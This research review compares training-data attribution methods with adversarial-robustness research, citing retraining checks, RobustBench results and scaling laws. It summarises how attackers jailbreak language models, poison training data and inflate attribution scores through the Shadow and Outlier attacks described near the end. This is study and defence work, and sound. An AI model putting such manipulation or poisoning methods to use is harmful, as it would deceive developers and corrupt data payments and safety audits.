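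Liu and colleagues also checked their scores by retraining. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short passages, then removed 50 passages one at a time and repeated the training. On GPT-2, scores from a method that follows the training run and accounts for the optimiser had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC. However, each run had only 16 training steps, and they did not retrain any model above 7 billion parameters. The 110-billion-parameter result is about speed and memory, and is little evidence of accuracy.

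They also used the library during fine-tuning. At each step, they dropped the half of the batch that seemed least useful for summarising conversations. A model with about a billion parameters reached a perplexity of 5.11 on held-out summaries, compared with 6.31 when it trained on everything. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

### Bidirectional gradient optimisation

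Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation. They train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the output more likely, and another copy for ten steps to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of both copies on every training passage. If $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the parameters of the two copies, the score of passage $x^i$ is

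$$\big|\ell(x^i,\theta_-)-\ell(x^i,\theta_+)\big|$$

The method assumes that if learning or unlearning the output greatly changes the loss on a passage, the passage probably had a large effect on the output too. It needs no gradients for individual passages, but every new output requires running both copies of the model on the whole training set. Running a model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same data, so attributing one sentence would take about two thirds as much as one training pass over that set.

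Berdoz and colleagues trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on a small set of books. They used a version of the tail-patch test that counts both increases and decreases in an output's probability. On Wikipedia, the top ten passages from their method changed the probability by 77.7%, compared with 57.0% for keyword search, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random passages.

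Differences between the tests may explain why TrackStar's poor result seems to contradict the Google experiment. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models, attributed whole generated sentences instead of short answers, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the test prompts. Counting changes in both directions also gives a method credit for finding passages that make an output less likely.

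They then removed between 20 and 100 of the highest-ranked passages from the book collection and retrained from scratch. This raised the loss on the output more than removing the passages ranked highest by TrackStar, keyword search or text embeddings. This is the right kind of test, and it covers pretraining as well as fine-tuning, but the result is an average over only four generated sentences.

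### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Instead of attributing a large model directly, a developer might study a much smaller one trained on the same data. DsDm relies on this approach, and the lab examined when it works in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025). They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, including some from single sources such as Wikipedia and some chosen by selection methods. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that led to low loss in small models also led to low loss in a model with 760 million parameters.

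The results of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated strongly with those of the large model, although it took 175 times less compute to train. This was true even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. A possible explanation is that loss improves whenever a model gives the right answer a slightly higher probability, while accuracy changes only when that answer becomes the model's first choice.

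The smallest models had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute. Their results matched the large model's less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of mostly factual questions. Predictions for individual SQuAD questions were also less reliable, even with the 57-million-parameter model. A developer could therefore choose the right dataset overall but misjudge its effect on a particular answer.

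The ten datasets also differed greatly from one another. Ranking Wikipedia against other sources is much easier than predicting the effect of removing a few documents, so Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution separately. They used TRAK on image classifiers and measured how well scores from a small network predicted the outputs of a large one after retraining on random subsets. On ImageNet, this measure, the LDS, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small network was 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller. Small networks were almost as useful as large ones for TRAK, but the LDS was low even with large networks. A more accurate method might lose more when applied to a small model.

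Smaller models selected text for DsDm as well as the 760-million-parameter model did, down to about a quarter of its compute. Below that, the selected text became less useful, though it was still much better than random text. The original DsDm experiments selected text with 125-million-parameter models, about a tenth the size of the largest model trained on that text. A larger model might have selected better text but would have needed more compute.

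The lab could not afford to train models with more than 760 million parameters. Google's 8-billion-parameter model took about 220 times as much compute to train as the lab's largest, by the usual estimate from parameter and token counts. These experiments therefore can't establish whether small models predict how data affects the largest current models.

### How far attribution methods agree

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth reported in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that different methods often rank training data differently. If the methods all measured influence accurately, their rankings should be similar. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods based on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets, and had each method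 score 1,000 documents.

Methods tended to agree only with others of the same type. Rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings from text embeddings. This pattern varied little between models. It suggests that a developer can't substitute a fast text search for gradient attribution, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

Schoenegger and Roth argue that rank correlation can miss useful agreement between attribution methods. They also tested whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method predicts which document another method ranks higher. Some pairs of gradient methods did well on this test despite almost no rank correlation, and the researchers concluded that such methods agree about the relative importance of documents.

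That conclusion is doubtful, because the test fits a separate coefficient for each output and the coefficient can be negative. A method that ranked the documents in reverse order would get a perfect score. If two methods agreed on half of the outputs and gave reversed rankings on the other half, they would do well on the pairwise test, but their average rank correlation would be close to zero. Neither could then replace the other unless a user knew which rankings to reverse.

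The comparison also doesn't show which methods are right. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models, and two methods can agree because they make the same error.

### Judging attribution by pretraining decisions

In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also from November 2026, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue for a more practical standard: attribution should help developers find general properties of useful text, which they can then use to choose data for later models. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. Data that helped a model earlier may also no longer help it much, while other data becomes useful only after the model has learned something else.

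They illustrate the argument with a 2025 study by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top 10% of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The scores for whole documents had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common words and isolated unusual tokens. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and looked for clusters of high scores. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency. Penalising the tokens chosen using the small model also reduced toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters.

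This is one of the clearest successes for attribution in pretraining, because Coalson and colleagues changed the data and measured the new models. Matlin and colleagues point out that all the models used the same text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method found a property that would identify harmful tokens in a new dataset. It also doesn't show whether a simple toxicity classifier would have done as well with less computation.

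They want researchers to compare attribution with such simpler filters at equal total compute, including the compute used to find the useful properties. By this standard, DsDm did not save compute at the sizes the lab tested, because scoring the passages took more compute than the better selection saved.

Comparing methods at equal total compute makes sense for choosing pretraining data, but less so for other uses of attribution. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave a dangerous answer may accept a slow method if it is accurate, and a good filter for future data would not answer that question. Matlin and colleagues limit their claim to pretraining and report no new experiments. They say the claim would fail if criteria derived from attribution did not beat simpler filters on new text when both used the same total compute.

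## Is data attribution a more tractable route to reliability than robustness?

Calling a model reliable can mean that it makes few errors on average, that its errors aren't concentrated on one group of inputs, or that it gives the right answer even when an attacker has chosen the input. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate on most photographs but only 40% accurate on a group that makes up 5% of the total. Its average accuracy is still about 95%, and it might get every photograph wrong under attack.

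A route to reliability is tractable here if researchers can measure success, their results improve steadily, and developers can afford the methods.

### The argument for attribution

The claim that attribution is the more tractable route is pieced together from separate writings by the lab's members. In his Waterloo abstract, Ilyas says he wants developers to build models "that they can be confident will work in the wild", so he studies how training data, among other things, shapes a model's performance, robustness and biases. He treats robustness as one of the properties that data affects, not as a rival line of research.

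Georgiev and colleagues come closer to a claim about tractability. Their unlearning method relies on attribution, so they expect any advance in attribution to improve the method directly.

The full argument for data attribution would be that many failures originate in the training data, that retraining can show whether an attribution method's predictions are right, and that these predictions have become much more accurate within a few years and suggest how to repair the model. The argument would also include the contrast with robustness, where researchers have worked for most of a decade on tiny changes to small images without solving the problem.

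### The state of adversarial robustness

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 result from each year's entries against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. If a stronger attack has since lowered a defence's score, the table uses the lower score.

| Year of entry | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
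|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry is the Madry Lab's network. Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 percentage points since then, but about 22 of those came in the first two years. The best network still gets more than a quarter of the attacked images wrong.

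Many defences did much worse than their designers hoped, and four on the list have a robust accuracy below 2%. The paper *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, because a defence might be tuned to resist AutoAttack and little else. One 2024 defence, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, and so lost first place.

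The newest entries date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench models in July 2026, and the newest CIFAR-10 models among them also date from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting results.

Bunzel measured how much these defences reduce accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the difference was 8.5 points, even though the perturbation limit was half as large. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so they made more than twelve times as many errors. The comparison between similar designs may understate the loss, since many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra images.

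Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unmodified images depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary network correctly classifies 96% of unmodified images and none of the attacked ones, while a robust network correctly classifies 93.7% and 73.7%. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than 3% of the images. A developer who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake would choose the robust network even if attacks were much rarer than that.

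### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images $D$:

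$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The other letters are fitted constants, though $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited and perfectly realistic images.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same training compute as the previous best method in their comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that was less than a third of the size and about one point more robust. Their largest network reached 73.71%, the current record, after training on 300 million different artificial images.

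Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then used for the largest models. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but even if the estimate is that much too high, it would still take three years on 25,000 processors for a dataset of images 32 pixels wide. The researchers conclude that progress requires better algorithms and network designs.

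They also found that the test included invalid images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. The team judged 727 of these invalid because hardly anyone could recognise the labelled object. Some had become unclear, and others now looked like a different class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

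If people recognised every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for both estimates, but the support is weak because only three people took part and the attack altered the images to fool the network, not people. Still, the invalid images show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

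### Adversarial problems in language models

People can still get most language models to produce output that their developers tried to prevent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial problems in these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in image models were. With images, researchers agreed on what counted as a failure and how much an attacker could change, and they could use gradients to search for the worst case. With language models, someone has to judge whether an output is harmful, any text might be an attack, and automatic searches often miss failures that people find. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test.

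Newer models are often harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be real progress against typical attacks, but they see very little in the worst case. They also discuss a more optimistic view, that the work only looks harder because researchers have moved from simplified problems to real ones. This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't make the real problems more tractable.

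They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrow, well-defined problems, as researchers once could by limiting pixel changes. Data attribution might seem to be such a problem, since its central question is exactly defined.

### Whether failures originate in the data

There is good evidence that many failures originate in the training data. In *Robust ML*, Mądry lists the three failures that worried him most: adversarial examples, data poisoning, and brittleness when the data in use differ from the training data. Poisoning is a fault in the data by definition. Brittleness often results from a misleading pattern in the training data, such as the pen marks on chest X-rays. The lab's 2019 experiments traced part of models' vulnerability to adversarial examples back to predictive patterns in the images.

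However, finding where a fault comes from does not fix it. Filtering fragile patterns out of the training images gave far less robustness than adversarial training.

Attribution methods can also score only the examples in a dataset. Suppose a model fails on X-rays from a new type of scanner because its training set had none. Removing existing images might not help. The developer might infer from the scores that the model relies on something peculiar to the old scanners, but would still have to collect X-rays from the new one.

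Some failures depend on how a model learns as well as on the data it learns from. For example, Shah and colleagues found that data augmentation made the networks they studied rely more on spider webs, so a developer who looked only for faulty photographs could miss the cause.

### Whether retraining can check the predictions

Attribution has a more measurable target than robustness because retraining can test its claims. If someone claims that removing 200 training images will reverse a prediction, anyone with the data can remove them, retrain the model and check the result. The result varies with the random seed, but more training runs reduce that uncertainty. Robust accuracy has no equivalent check, because a better attack may still exist when every known attack fails, and rerunning the known attacks won't reveal it.

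Only people who have the training data and can afford to retrain the model can run this check. Rando and colleagues describe the same obstacle in two related areas, studying poisoned data and determining whether a model was trained on a particular text. Both require comparing the model with one trained without the data in question, and a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars.

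They add that removal is hard to define when a dataset covers much of the internet. A model might know most of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia pages without having trained on the books. Removing one copy of the text would then reveal little about the source of the model's knowledge. So the obstacles that make adversarial research harder for language models also affect attribution.

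A successful check also supports estimates only for the kind of change that was tested. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different interventions.

The most serious limitation is that the usual test, the linear datamodeling score, measures average performance on random subsets, which can reveal little about the worst case. For example, an ordinary image classifier on RobustBench correctly classifies 94.78% of the unmodified test images and none of the attacked ones. There are more than $10^{1{,}200}$ ways to remove 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and accurate predictions for a hundred random choices don't rule out large errors for a carefully chosen set. The original datamodels predicted the effects of several deliberate removals well, but nobody designed those removals to make the predictions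 fail.

### Whether attribution has improved faster

The best data-attribution scores rose sharply between 2023 and 2025. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74% over six years.

Progress on robustness is better documented than progress on attribution. RobustBench uses one test set, one perturbation limit and one standard set of attacks, so its figures from 2018 and 2024 are comparable. Attribution studies differ in the share of data they remove, the number of training runs they average and whether they fix the random seed. Attribution has improved, but its scores can't be read as a steady rise on one scale.

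Better attribution scores also don't automatically make models more reliable. Unlearning quality began to level off before datamodel accuracy did, so advances in attribution may carry over to unlearning less directly than Georgiev and colleagues expect.

The two approaches also require different amounts of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each step of adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. With the computation needed for a full adversarial training run, a developer could instead train an ordinary network and compute MAGIC scores for about two outputs. That might be enough to investigate a subgroup failure, since one output could be the average loss on a group of inputs. It would be far too little to investigate thousands of separate errors, whereas adversarial training gives some protection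 on every input. TRAK requires little enough computation to explain many outputs, but its explanations are much less accurate than MAGIC's.

### Whether findings lead to repairs

Attribution has produced useful repairs. Jain and colleagues removed training images that attribution scored as harmful, which made a face classifier much more accurate on the group it had classified least accurately. Robustness research also turns findings into repairs, since adversarial training uses each failure it finds as a new training example.

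It is easy to read too much into a repair that works. Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that need different evidence:

- which data contributed to a behaviour
- what property of those data might explain it
- whether the explanation predicts new results
- whether changing the data helps
- how the data shaped the model's internal computation.

If removing mislabelled faces improves a classifier, then changing the data helped, but this doesn't prove that the labels were the reason. The same images might also have been unusually dark or blurred. If removing them doesn't help, either the explanation or the attribution estimate could be wrong.

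Repairing one behaviour can also make a model worse at other things. When Zachary Coalson and colleagues reduced toxic language by removing half of the training documents, the model's perplexity on ordinary text worsened by 21%, and it did 13% worse on the LAMBADA passage-completion test. Matlin and colleagues want developers to measure the targeted behaviour, related abilities, safety and general language skill together, so that they notice if a gain in one comes with an unacceptable loss in another. They also warn that unlearning can suppress a behaviour without removing what produces it, and that training on other facts can bring the behaviour back.

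### How people can manipulate attribution scores

If companies pay for training data according to attribution scores, suppliers have a reason to inflate them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, study a scheme in which the developer finds the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for each validation example and pays the supplier of each one a fixed amount. If $V$ is the validation set and $Z_a$ the attacker's data, the attacker's share of all payments is

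$$c=\frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{z\in Z_a}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf{1}\big[z\text{ is among the top }k\text{ for }v\big]$$

The attacker can make only small changes to real examples, and can't see the other suppliers' data, the validation set or the scores. But the developer updates the model periodically and keeps most of the old data, so the attacker can learn from the current version before supplying data for the next.

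Wang and colleagues propose two attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the attacker knows the training method and can obtain similar data. The attacker trains several substitute models, estimates the scores that the new examples would receive, and adjusts the examples to raise those scores. The estimate multiplies the loss gradient of each new example by that of each validation example, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the substitutes after every adjustment.

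The Outlier Attack needs only query access to the current model. Unusual training examples tend to have high influence, so the attacker turns real examples into adversarial examples for the current model and supplies those. The attack therefore uses a technique from robustness research to distort attribution.

In tests on image classification and text generation, the Shadow Attack raised the attacker's payments to 200–456% of their original level, and the Outlier Attack raised them to 185–643%. A supplier due 1% of the payments could therefore end up with more than 6%. These ranges follow the paper's introduction, but the abstract describes them as the size of the increase.

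A more accurate attribution method might not prevent this. If an altered image has a large effect on the trained model, its high score is correct, and the problem is paying for influence without checking whether that influence is useful. Better accuracy would help only where the attack exploits an error in the estimate.

Other attribution scores are vulnerable too. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) manipulated estimates of how strongly a model has memorised particular examples. Their attack also needs only the model's outputs and takes little computation. They derive conditions under which such estimates are inherently fragile. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely considered participants who manipulate the scores while keeping the model useful.

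This matters little to a developer debugging a trusted dataset, but a great deal for payments, copyright claims and searches for poisoned data, where someone gains from a wrong answer. In those uses, attribution needs the worst-case testing that has made robustness research so slow. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a map of which data produce which abilities could help an attacker decide what to poison.

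### What only robustness research can offer

Some attackers choose a model's input after training is over, so the developer can't find the attack in the training set. Selecting ordinary training data carefully may make a model somewhat harder to fool, but it doesn't involve searching for the worst input. In some tasks, such as the artificial one that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, no choice of training data can make a classifier both highly accurate and robust.

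For some defences, researchers can also prove that no perturbation within the limit will change a prediction. This certified robustness covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images the attack failed to break. The network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly, which is a large sacrifice of accuracy. But the leaderboard ranks networks by their results under attack, so this entry is a poor guide to the best certificates available. Attribution has some theoretical bounds, but the one Saunshi and colleagues proved for removing a chosen group of examples weakens exponentially as the group grows.

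Data and robustness are still not alternatives, since much of the recent progress in robustness on CIFAR-10 came from training on more images. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on artificial images reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%. These images helped because the researchers used them for adversarial training.

### Different questions and a fair comparison

Attribution and robustness can also be seen as addressing different questions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Madry co-wrote, describes robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". In the notation $f_A(x;S)$, attribution concerns what happens when the training set $S$ changes and the input $x$ stays the same, while robustness concerns changes to $x$ after training on a fixed $S$.

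The usual tests differ in another way too. Attribution researchers mostly report averages over random changes, while robustness researchers report the worst change they can find. Either standard can apply to either kind of change:

| What changes | Average over typical changes | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Linear datamodeling score | Data support, poisoning attacks |
| Input | Accuracy on blurred or noisy images | Robust accuracy |

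MAGIC's score of 0.96 is an average over changes to the training data, while a robust accuracy of 74% measures the worst case over changes to the input. Attribution looks easier partly because its standard test is easier. Worst-case changes to the training data are also difficult to deal with, since removing a few hundred chosen images can reverse many predictions.

The two approaches also help at different stages. An attack searches for inputs on which a model fails, while attribution starts from an existing output and looks for its causes in the data. A developer can't tell from attribution alone which future inputs the model will fail on, although being able to do so is part of what Ilyas means by "predictably reliable".

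Attribution is therefore more tractable than robustness when a model makes ordinary errors or fails on a particular group, the developer has the data that caused the problem, and retraining is affordable. It does not replace robustness when an attacker controls the input. For the largest language models, there is currently no affordable way to verify the most important claims of either approach.

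A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same failure, with the same total compute, and judge the finished models by the same measure. Jain and colleagues came close to this for subgroup failures. On photographs of faces, their attribution method did about as well as training that directly minimised the worst group's loss. A full comparison would also count the extra group labels the direct method needed and the compute attribution needed to score the images.

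To test whether attribution helps against attacks on inputs, researchers could adversarially train two networks on equally large sets of images, one chosen by attribution and the other by a simple filter. They would count the compute used to choose the images, and test both networks with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for each. If attribution produced the more robust network, it would have improved adversarial training, not replaced it.

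Data poisoning allows the most direct comparison between attribution and robustness, because a developer can either use attribution to search for the planted examples and delete them or use robust training to limit their effect. The attacker should know which defence the developer uses. Otherwise, attribution could seem to work only until someone designs an attack against it, as happened with many early adversarial defences.
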